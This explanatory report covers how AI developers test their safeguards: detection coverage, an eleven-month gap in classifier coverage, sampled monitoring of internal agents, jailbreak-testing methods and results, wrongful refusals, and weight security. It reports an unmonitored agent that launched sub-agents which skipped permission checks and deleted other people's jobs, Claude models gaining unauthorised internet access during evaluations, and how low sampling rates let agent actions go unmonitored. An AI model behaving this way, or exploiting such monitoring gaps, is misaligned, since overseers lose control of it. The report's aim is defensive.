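Many AI developers, like other companies, buy part of their detection from security vendors. Virkud, Inam and colleagues report in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* that at least 19 vendors have used ATT&CK in their advertising. They studied three commercial endpoint products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, which monitor laptops and servers for signs of attack. They took 2,251 rules from these products as of October 2022 and counted how many of ATT&CK's 191 techniques had at least one rule.

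| Rule set | Tagged rules | Techniques with a rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |
| Sigma (crowdsourced) | 2,195 | 151 | 79% |

The commercial figures fell to 25–26% when the researchers removed rules that the vendors rated as low or medium risk. Those rules do produce alerts, but analysts with more alerts than they can read will look at these last, if at all. Sigma has the highest coverage, but its rules may not all have gone through the same quality checks.

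Fifty-three techniques (27.7%) had no rule in any of the three commercial products. For some, every known detection method produces too many false alarms. Others happen where an endpoint product can't monitor, such as on social media, or can only be recognised by someone who knows what is normal in that company. A lab would do better to record which other safeguard deals with each of these techniques, or that none does, than to add rules just to mark them as covered.

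Coverage was thin for exfiltration and lateral movement, which both matter for the theft of model weights. ATT&CK had nine exfiltration techniques, of which only one had rules in all three products and only four had rules in any of them. Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement was the best sign of a high-risk account, but of its nine techniques, two had rules in all three products and five had rules in at least one. A lab with these products could still detect a theft, because large outgoing transfers may be easier to spot at the edge of the network than on a single machine, but somebody has to check that the network safeguard exists.

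A single narrow rule can be enough to turn a square green. The study prints an Elastic rule, tagged with Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, that looks for email traffic on one unusual port number used by one family of malware. The rule would miss a thief who sent data out through any other channel.

Vendors also labelled the same behaviour differently. Virkud and colleagues compared the ATT&CK labels for 37 threats, such as particular malware or software vulnerabilities, that at least two of the rule sets mentioned by name. Vendors had assigned different techniques, and sometimes different tactics, to rules that detected overlapping behaviour. The labels were equally valid, since analysts usually assign them by individual judgement. But a lab that changed vendors might see a square go from red to green with no change in what it could detect, and two labs with the same green square might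 be watching for different attacks.

The percentages are four years old and the products have changed since, but the conclusion about labels is probably less out of date. Virkud and colleagues judged ATT&CK coverage a poor measure of how well a product can detect attacks, and say that discussions with one of the vendors supported this.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

Even careful labels on a rule don't show which traffic the rule is applied to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the best-documented example from an AI developer, an eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers against biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, and ended in April 2026. During that time, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where outside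 workers converse with models and rate the answers.

Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic had left the vetting of these workers to outside vendors. Many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less ambitious attackers in Anthropic's threat model, who want to make known weapons. Anthropic said a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

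The cause was a single flag, a setting attached to the traffic, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so exchanges that a classifier would have caught left no record for reviewers. If only the blocking had failed, the harmful exchanges that went through might still have produced alerts. With logging off too, there were no alerts, and it was hard to tell whether users were behaving well or the safeguard was missing.

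Regression tests, which check that what worked before still works, would not have helped much either. The classifiers had never run on these platforms, so comparing one month with the next would have shown no change.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5, prompted to flag harmful biological content, over every human turn from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

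This is fairly good evidence about the 62, but it is weaker for the red-teaming transcripts, where a careful attacker might be. Anthropic itself said that a threat actor could have got in through a red-teaming job, and anyone with that job would have had a good excuse for asking about weapons. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that the model had flagged, and five of those 378 came from someone with bad intentions, there is about a 66% chance that the random sample contained none of the five. Even if it did contain one, the reader would have had to tell a malicious question from one that the vendor was paying someone to ask.

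Anthropic says the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the argument is that someone would need weeks of sustained interaction to get meaningful help with a weapon. That is plausible, but short conversations don't rule out sustained interaction. The figures work out at about 2,700 exchanges per person, and a patient user could spread one project over many brief sessions. In the same report, Anthropic argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days because harmful projects can look innocent one request at a time. A review would need to group transcripts by person to check for such projects.

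The discovery also led Anthropic to revise an earlier rating. Its first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, rated the relevant risk as very low. Anthropic now says the rating should have been low, because the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The report could have been right about every safeguard it examined and still have reached the wrong rating, because it left out a place where the safeguards weren't running.

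Anthropic concludes that there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is a reasonable inference, because the gap required only a flag with a side effect and a platform missing from a list, and both are common in large companies. Anthropic says it published the failure partly so that other developers would check for the same problem. According to The Next Web, no other developer has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The others may have no such gaps, or they may not have found or disclosed them.

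### Monitoring that covers a sample

Some gaps are deliberate. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of AI agents after the fact, mainly to catch models that act against their users or weaken the company's security. It would be expensive to have a strong model read everything, so the company sampled some of the traffic. According to ai.rud.is, the August report gives these rates:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
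|---|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Answers only | All |
| Other answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Answers only | 5% |
| Potentially consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompts and answers | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and answers | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompts and answers | 0.02%, not consistently |

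Someone could truthfully describe all five rows as monitored. Sampling works well for frequent behaviour, but whether it catches a single bad episode depends heavily on the sampling rate. If the system samples each action independently at a rate of 0.2%, an agent that takes 300 actions has about a 45% chance of having at least one read, and that one will most likely be harmless.

After the first monitor reads agent sessions, a second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 sessions a week to researchers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that this stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's evaluations it also discarded most of the true positives. A high detection rate at the first stage would therefore be weak evidence of how many cases reached a person. Anthropic had measured this loss itself, but a lab that tests only the first monitor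 would miss it.

In one incident outside the sample, an employee whose use of AI was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents with a setting that skips permission checks, and none of them was monitored. One deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster, and people found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record. If the agent had quietly copied something instead, no missing jobs would have alerted anyone.

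Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

### A network setting that nobody had verified

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, as is normal in capability tests. The third-party environment they ran in was supposed to be closed, and the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but someone had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet.

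Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had no process for verifying that the environment was sealed. It generally reviewed only a sample of the evaluation transcripts afterwards. It began to investigate after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped, so Anthropic's routine checks had not found the problem.

Anthropic needed several attempts to find out how far the problem extended. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked the company what the 141,006 runs in its first review had included, and whether it could now affirm that there were only three incidents. By September, Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). It identified four evaluations, all built by the same partner, in which its models had reached the open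 internet. Testing the connection before each evaluation would have taken much less work.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. It also wants prompts to include an instruction not to use the internet, rather than a statement that the model can't. That way, the model still has a correct instruction if the network is misconfigured.

### Checks that would have found these gaps

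Simple, repeated checks would have revealed most of these failures. The table lists a check for each failure and the result that would have indicated it.

| Gap | Routine check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A rule sees only some implementations | Run a harmless test of each known implementation after every change to the rule | Some tests raise no alert |
| Two products use one label for different behaviour | Run the same test against both | Only one product detects it |
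| Classifiers are not running on a platform | Every day, send a harmless request that the classifiers have orders to block | The model answers |
| Logging is off | Compare the number of flags on each platform with its traffic | A busy platform has no flags |
| Agents run outside monitoring | Compare the model servers' usage records with the monitor's records | Usage with no matching record |
| A filter discards real cases | Insert known bad examples before the filter | They don't reach a reviewer |
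| A closed environment is open | Try to reach an outside address before every run | The connection succeeds |

These checks deal with the first four questions and part of the fifth. To cover the rest, the lab can stage a harmless event without warning the analysts and time their response from the event itself rather than from the alert. Anthropic contained the contractors' misuse of an API key within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then the route had been open for several weeks. The drill should also record what the analysts decided, because people can dismiss a correct alert. Anthropic found that reviewers had approved some flawed training environments that its automated monitors had correctly flagged.

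Checking flag counts requires a rough idea of the normal rate. Anthropic's review found 1,197 high-risk transcripts over about 335 days, or between three and four a day. The live classifiers would have produced a different number, and red-teaming tends to come in bursts. Still, several weeks without any flags on platforms that handled about 400,000 exchanges a day should have led someone to ask why.

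In February Anthropic's risk assessors had not considered the human feedback platforms, so a daily test on every platform they had considered would have passed without checking the human feedback ones. It is safer to build the list of platforms by starting from the servers that run the models, since every request has to reach them, and tracing requests back to their sources. Any source that nobody can identify goes on the list as uncovered until someone identifies it.

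The lab should also keep a list of exemptions. There are good reasons to run a model without a classifier, so a lab will probably always have flags that allow it. Each flag should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date, and a regular report should show how much traffic it exempts and whose. The first such report would have shown that a flag for internal use applied to 50,000 outside workers. Blocking and logging should also have separate switches, so that the lab can still log exempt traffic.

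The test request has to take the same route as a real user's. If an employee sends it from a staff account, which may have its own exemption, an answer from the model could look normal. This may be part of why nobody at Anthropic noticed sooner, since its own teams were working on the same platforms with a flag meant for them. A tester using an ordinary vendor worker's login would have had no reason to expect an answer.

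## Testing safeguards against jailbreaks

A developer needs to know how hard its safeguards are to get past, as well as where they run. A useful jailbreak test measures this difficulty in hours or dollars, because a skilled tester with enough time usually succeeds. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

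### The layers under test

A harmful request to a well-defended model has to get past several safeguards, and each needs something different from a test.

| Layer | What it does | What a test of it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model itself to decline | Runs with the other layers switched off |
| Input and output classifiers | Block requests or answers as they happen | Ordinary traffic as well as attacks |
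| Later review of logs | Looks for patterns across many conversations | Weeks of activity by the same tester |
| Account bans | Remove people who keep trying | An estimate of what a new account costs |
| Identity checks | Make new accounts harder to get, and open riskier help to vetted users | Attempts to get through under a false identity |
| Patching | Retrains the model and classifiers on jailbreaks that have come to light | Attempts to revive a patched jailbreak |

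OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes most of these layers in one product. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, which decides whether an answer breaks the rules. Accounts that reach a risk threshold may get automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI can then make the model stricter for that user, or suspend or ban the account. Its threat model includes people who spread harmful work over several sessions, accounts and products. A test that scores one conversation at a time can't show whether log review would catch these people.

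Testers should attack the layers separately as well as together. If the model refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests, the output classifier behind it has only one answer to block, and a broken classifier could go unnoticed for months. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI switched off some safeguards and some account enforcement so that the testers could probe individual parts. It also let them read its monitoring models' reasoning, which helped them find weaknesses faster than an outsider could.

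### Measuring the cost of evasion

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a full test for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that risk stays below a stated level. The test covers attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

The test starts with a set of harmful requests written by specialists in the threat. The requests cover each stage of the path to harm, in roughly the proportions that a real attacker would need. The specialists keep the list from the team that builds the safeguards, which might otherwise tune the safeguards to those requests. If some requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute milder ones, but it must justify this, for example by showing that it trains its safeguards to refuse the milder requests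 just as thoroughly as the dangerous ones.

The testers must be at least as capable as the attacker. Clymer and colleagues recommend using contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, along with members of the public recruited through a bounty. Contractors get a wage plus a bonus for success, while bounty participants are paid only if they succeed. Contractors should not own shares in the developer, because someone who profits from a launch has a reason not to find weaknesses. Testers may word the requests however they like and make them in any order. They may also use anything the novice could use, including other AI models and jailbreaks for sale.

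Each answer gets a grade from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The comparison with the model without safeguards matters because a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this effect at Anthropic with two jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker using either would have got past the safeguards but had a noticeably worse model to work with. The gap between the two suggests that someone could find a third jailbreak that reduces accuracy less, so a developer shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making the model worse.

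A novice often can't tell whether an answer is right, which is hard to reproduce in a test. Clymer and colleagues let testers submit an answer every five minutes without penalty and tell them the grade, which makes the task easier than a real attack. Penalising wrong submissions would be more realistic, but it works only until the testers learn the correct answers, which they will after a few rounds.

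For each tester, the developer then plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading the safeguards. This evasion-cost curve typically stays flat for a long time, then climbs steeply if the tester finds a universal jailbreak. Each tester gets a separate curve because an average can hide one tester's success. If nine testers get no requests answered in 50 hours and the tenth gets all of them answered, the average is 10%, but the tenth could post the method online for everyone else.

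The shape of the curve matters less for harms where a few answers are enough to do serious damage. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make in such cases. The developer should then look mainly at how long the flat stretch of the curve lasts.

### Adding back bans and patches

Banning testers' accounts during the test would disrupt this measurement. Testers would spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and a run of bad luck would distort a tester's curve. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave the accounts open, tell testers each time they would have lost one, and add a fixed time penalty to their total. Testers still have a reason to avoid bans, since each one makes their result worse. The size of the penalty comes from a separate exercise, in which another team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts adjust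 the figure for methods that the team can't legally try.

Patching has the opposite problem, since it would hardly happen during a short test. The hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. A novice may use only three answers a day, so a jailbreak might stop working before it helps much. A tester with the same jailbreak could get through the whole list in an afternoon. To correct for this, the developer also patches after every third answer.

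If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer has too few chances to test its patching. It can test patching separately by making many variations of one working jailbreak and giving each to a different tester. The time testers need to get answers again after a patch measures how long patching delays an attacker.

This example of one tester's curve uses invented numbers. There are 50 requests, a replacement account takes 6 hours to get, a patch would follow every third answer, and reviving a patched jailbreak takes 4 hours.

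| Hours spent on jailbreaks | Requests answered | Bans | Patches | Hours with bans and patches added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 30 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 52 |
| 40 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 76 |
| 50 | 26 | 6 | 8 | 118 |

Suppose the developer claims that nobody can get more than 5 answers in 40 hours. On the raw figures, this tester has 11 answers by then, which disproves the claim. If we add the time for bans and patches, the tester has only 2 answers at hour 40, which is consistent with the claim.

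The result depends on the accuracy of the 6-hour and 4-hour figures. If a new account took one hour and reviving a jailbreak took half an hour, the same tester would have about 7 answers by hour 40, and the claim would fail again. An attacker who buys accounts in bulk might lose even less time. A developer that relies on bans should publish the time it assumes for each one and repeat the separate exercise when accounts become easier to buy. It can then use the adjusted curve in a model of how many attackers would persist for that long.

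### Anthropic's classifier rounds

In 2024, tests by the British and American government institutes indicated that the models of the time were highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. Those results are now out of date because several developers have since added classifiers that screen conversations as they happen. Anthropic has published the most detailed results on its own classifiers. In 2025 it introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which were trained on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Cunningham and colleagues later retested that generation along with three successors.

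Anthropic ran these rounds mainly as a bounty, with support from the bounty company HackerOne. Participants looked for a single strategy to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded the answers against a rubric for each question. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues called a jailbreak "high-risk" if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

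| Classifier design | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 queries | Answered all eight | Reported time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 | 27 hours on average, for those four |
| One classifier that reads answers in context | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 100 hours, for that one |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one for what it flags | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0 | 33 hours on average, for all five |
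| Version for live use, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 | 30 hours |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the version for live use is the most robust. It also needs the least computation, about 3.5% as much as the first design, which makes it easier to run on all traffic. But finding one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries is weak evidence that this version is the most robust. If it were as easy to break as the one before it, there would still be a 48% chance of finding at most one in that many queries. If it were no better than the oldest design, the chance would be about 12%. These calculations treat the queries as independent, but one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea, so the real uncertainty is larger. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between some of the rounds.

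The rate per query is also misleading when testers automate their work, because sending ten times as many poor attempts makes the safeguard look ten times stronger. Hours are harder to inflate, but the result depends on whose hours are counted. The person who broke the live version needed 30 hours, while all the participants together put in an estimated 1,736 for that one success. The smaller figure is roughly how long the jailbreak took someone who turned out to have the right idea, but a group trying to produce it would need something closer to the larger one.

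No bounty participant found a jailbreak for the third design that answered all eight questions. The most important qualification, which Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote, is that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that had run only the bounty, with its 569,000 queries, would have concluded that nobody could find one.

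### Hours to a universal jailbreak

UK AISI records how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 report compares two leading systems released six months apart. For the older one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. The newer one took over 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers defend against most heavily. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

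Progress elsewhere has been slower. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of UK AISI's red team, put the time needed to break safeguards at about 10 minutes for types of request that developers had protected less. Breaking the latest models from different providers took from 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Across the models in a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort a company has put into its defences.

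The 2026 figures mostly concern cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives the same figure. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and no figure has been published for the final version.

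The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

Six hours is how long a specialist needs, sometimes with inside information. A novice could take much longer, or almost no time if somebody publishes the jailbreak. The figures are also hard to compare with Anthropic's because the definitions of a universal jailbreak differ. AISI looks for one that extracts answers nearly as accurate as those of a model without safeguards, while Anthropic's bounty asked for half the detail, on eight questions. A developer that quotes "hours to a universal jailbreak" should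 say which definition it used and what the testers could see.

### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

Expert time is expensive, so many published scores come from fixed sets of prompts that testers send to every model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes one such set from Scale AI, which sells red-teaming to AI developers. In September 2026 the company sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged each response and counted it as a violation if it was intended for an attack and specific enough to act on.

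The highest success rate was 44%, for an open-weight model. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. These differences are large enough to help someone choose between models, but they are weaker evidence about how much work an attacker would need. With 1,849 prompts, a rate just under 1% could still mean 18 successes, and one reusable jailbreak among them would be enough for an attacker. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs code. Their prompts don't test that because each is a single message.

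OpenAI's results show how far a score on a fixed test can fall when the attacker adapts. The table gives the share of prompts that two OpenAI models handled safely without the classifiers that normally protect them.

| Prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe biological misuse, from held-out synthetic, red-team and user data | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Severe biological misuse, written by attacker models to defeat past GPT models | 10.3% | 98.2% |
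| Cyber misuse, written the same way | 59.0% | 91.5% |

A developer that had only the first row would have thought GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals worked well. OpenAI points out that the drop to 10.3% is partly due to the test's design, because the company told the attacker models to break models like this one, but real attackers try to do that too.

The same reasoning applies to GPT-6 Astra's 98.2%. The attackers adapted those prompts to its predecessors, and Astra's training included attacks of this general kind. To check that the improvement would carry over, OpenAI kept one attacker model out of training and took half of the prompts from it. OpenAI also ran a test in which attackers read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. With a budget of, say, 50 attempts, the model passes only if it resists all 50. A model with a 98.2% chance of resisting each attempt would have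 only about a 40% chance of resisting all 50, if the attempts were independent. Astra did better than earlier models on this test as well.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has tried to put a price on adaptation. It broke known jailbreaks into components and built software that recombines them automatically. The software sent several hundred thousand prompts to four frontier models, and FAR.AI calculated what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

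- Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break in every domain tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.
- Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held against every attack, and FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak would cost more than $14,000 to find this way.

The last result calls for caution, because AISI's experts had broken GPT-5.6 in every round before its launch. The two tests may have involved different safeguards, since OpenAI had blocked AISI's attacks by the time it released the model. More likely, most of the difference arose because the software rearranged known components, while the experts could invent new ones. FAR.AI presents its results as a lower bound, and it found that for some models, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

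The leaderboard also leaves out narrow jailbreaks, which can matter just as much. CybersecAsia reports that soon after Claude Fable 5 launched, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for it, and the US government imposed export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown. Anthropic brought the model back with an updated classifier that it said blocked that exploit in over 99% of cases. This is a fixed test of one known attack, so it shows only that the patch works against that attack. To learn whether the underlying weakness is gone, testers would have to spend time trying to get the jailbreak working again.

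### Choosing the testers

Each kind of tester tends to miss something that another would find.

| Testers | Main cost | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of prompts | Writing and refreshing the prompts; repeating the test is cheap | Attackers who adapt, and any jailbreak newer than the set |
| Expert red team | Scarce specialists, for hours or weeks | Ideas outside the team's habits; how a novice would do |
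| Public bounty | Prizes, and staff to check the submissions | People who would rather keep or sell what they find; harms outside the posted questions |
| Automated attacker | Computing time | Attacks unlike the ones it can generate |

Fixed sets are most useful for comparing designs and for checking that an update hasn't broken something. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier red-teaming to choose between versions of a classifier before paying people to attack the final one. They took these exchanges only from testers whose work had not been used to train the classifiers, since otherwise the test would partly have measured memorization of the training data.

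OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. UK AISI's testers still found one in every round. Automated attacks can work, though, even against the best-defended systems. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a technique, announced in February 2026, that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against them. The experts who broke Anthropic's third design also used automated tools. The attacker to plan for is probably a skilled person using good software, and testing the two separately will underestimate both.

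OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards by replaying old jailbreaks, systematically varying them, and searching automatically for new ones, with access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One measured part of this testing took about 200,000 GPU-hours. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. Four private red-teaming companies, which could see which layer had blocked each attempt, found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. A jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that the policies forbid, and OpenAI then assessed how much of the model's ability it preserved. The companies' result doesn't show that there were no jailbreaks to find, since OpenAI's own search found some.

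A bounty also works only if people can report what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers need to give outside researchers effective reporting channels. A developer can easily test its own channel by having someone with no connections to the company submit a known jailbreak and timing the reply.

### Measuring wrongful refusals

A model that refused every request would pass every jailbreak test. OpenAI warns that some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Every robustness figure therefore needs to be reported with a second figure for how often the safeguards block legitimate use.

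One way to compare classifiers fairly is to set them to the same refusal rate first. In their early rounds, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted the classifiers they were comparing until each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, so any difference in robustness came from a better classifier rather than a stricter setting.

On live traffic, the 2025 classifiers had refused 0.38% of requests. The version for live use flagged 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, during which it only recorded what it would have blocked. Some of those flags were presumably correct, but wrongful refusals don't affect all users equally. For example, if one request in 500 concerned microbiology and all the refusals were of those requests, a quarter of microbiology requests would be refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that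 the classifier reading the model's internal activity flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. A developer should measure refusals among people whose work most resembles the threat, as well as across all users.

OpenAI's figures for biology show the trade-off more directly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested two OpenAI models with their safeguards on. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on the ratio of harmless to harmful requests, which is very high in ordinary use.

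The problem is worse in cybersecurity, where defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. Oathout and colleagues count a refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. They write four versions of a request on the same topic, each riskier than the last, and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk increases. Graders score what the user asked for before they see the response, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. The same working scanner therefore counts as a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target.

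Some developers try to avoid the trade-off by checking who is asking. Under its normal settings, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. It completed 92% for vetted users of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI now relies on vetting for much of the protection that refusals used to provide, so its threat model includes compromised accounts of trusted users. Compromising one of those accounts might be an easier way to get an exploit from Astra than finding a jailbreak, and a test of the safeguards should therefore include an attempt to do so.

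## Testing the protection of model weights

Testing how well a lab protects its model weights means attacking the lab's own network, with permission and without causing a real leak, whereas an outsider can test a jailbreak defence with little more than an account. There is also less public evidence from tests of weight protection than from jailbreak tests. Labs have described their safeguards against theft and the attackers they hope to stop, but they have published very few test results.

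### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND. It lists about 38 kinds of attack, estimates which attackers could carry out each one, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A lab at a given level should be able to stop attackers up to a certain class, defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

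| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
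| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

About a dozen of the 38 kinds of attack are probably feasible only for a state. A weakness to just one kind is usually enough for a lab to lose its weights, so a high pass rate can be misleading. If a lab had a 95% chance of stopping each of the 38, and the chances were independent, there would still be an 86% chance that at least one would work.

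Others have started to build a standard from RAND's levels, though RAND does not intend them as one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) is the first version of a set of requirements for the top level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapted the framework to a lab's technical know-how, with 44 kinds of attack and five levels of its own. Know-how can leak in a short conversation, so some defences that work for a file as large as a model's weights do little to protect it. Neither document replaces the 2024 levels for weights.

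The budgets in the table probably need updating, though, because they date from before AI agents could do much of an intruder's work. $10,000 buys a more capable attack now than it did in 2024. A lab that tests itself against one of these classes should give its testers current AI models as well as the budget.

### What the labs claim

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale directly. They recommended higher levels for more dangerous capabilities, up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Recommending SL4 sets a target and does not show that the lab has reached it. OpenAI's security principles are too general to place on the scale.

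Anthropic uses its own scale, and in May 2025 it activated the third level, ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and states that attack many targets at once, but not states that single out Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, or sophisticated insiders.

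This claim is close to RAND's third class, minus the insiders who can reach systems that handle the weights. It is clearer than most because it names the attackers, but it does not specify how much time and what resources they have, which a tester would need to know to prove it wrong. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledges that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet stop the attackers this claim excludes.

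### What a working safeguard looks like

Anthropic has published a list of its main safeguards for weights. Most of them should produce a result that a tester can observe. The table suggests a test for each of six safeguards, based on one such result. Anthropic has published something similar only for the fifth.

| Safeguard | What it should do | Result that would show it working |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outbound data | Make copying a very large file slow and conspicuous | Staff stop the transfer of a dummy file long before it is complete |
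| Approval by two people | Keep one person, or one stolen account, from opening the weights | Requests without a second approval fail, and colleagues turn down requests with poor reasons |
| Fewer standing accounts | Reduce the number of accounts that can reach the weights at any moment | A surprise count matches the approved list, and removed accounts no longer work |
| Outbound traffic blocked by default | Let machines contact only approved addresses | A harmless connection to an unapproved address fails from every cluster, and the attempt appears in the logs |
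| Separate network zones | Keep an intruder in a less sensitive system away from the weights | Machines that shouldn't be able to exchange traffic can't |
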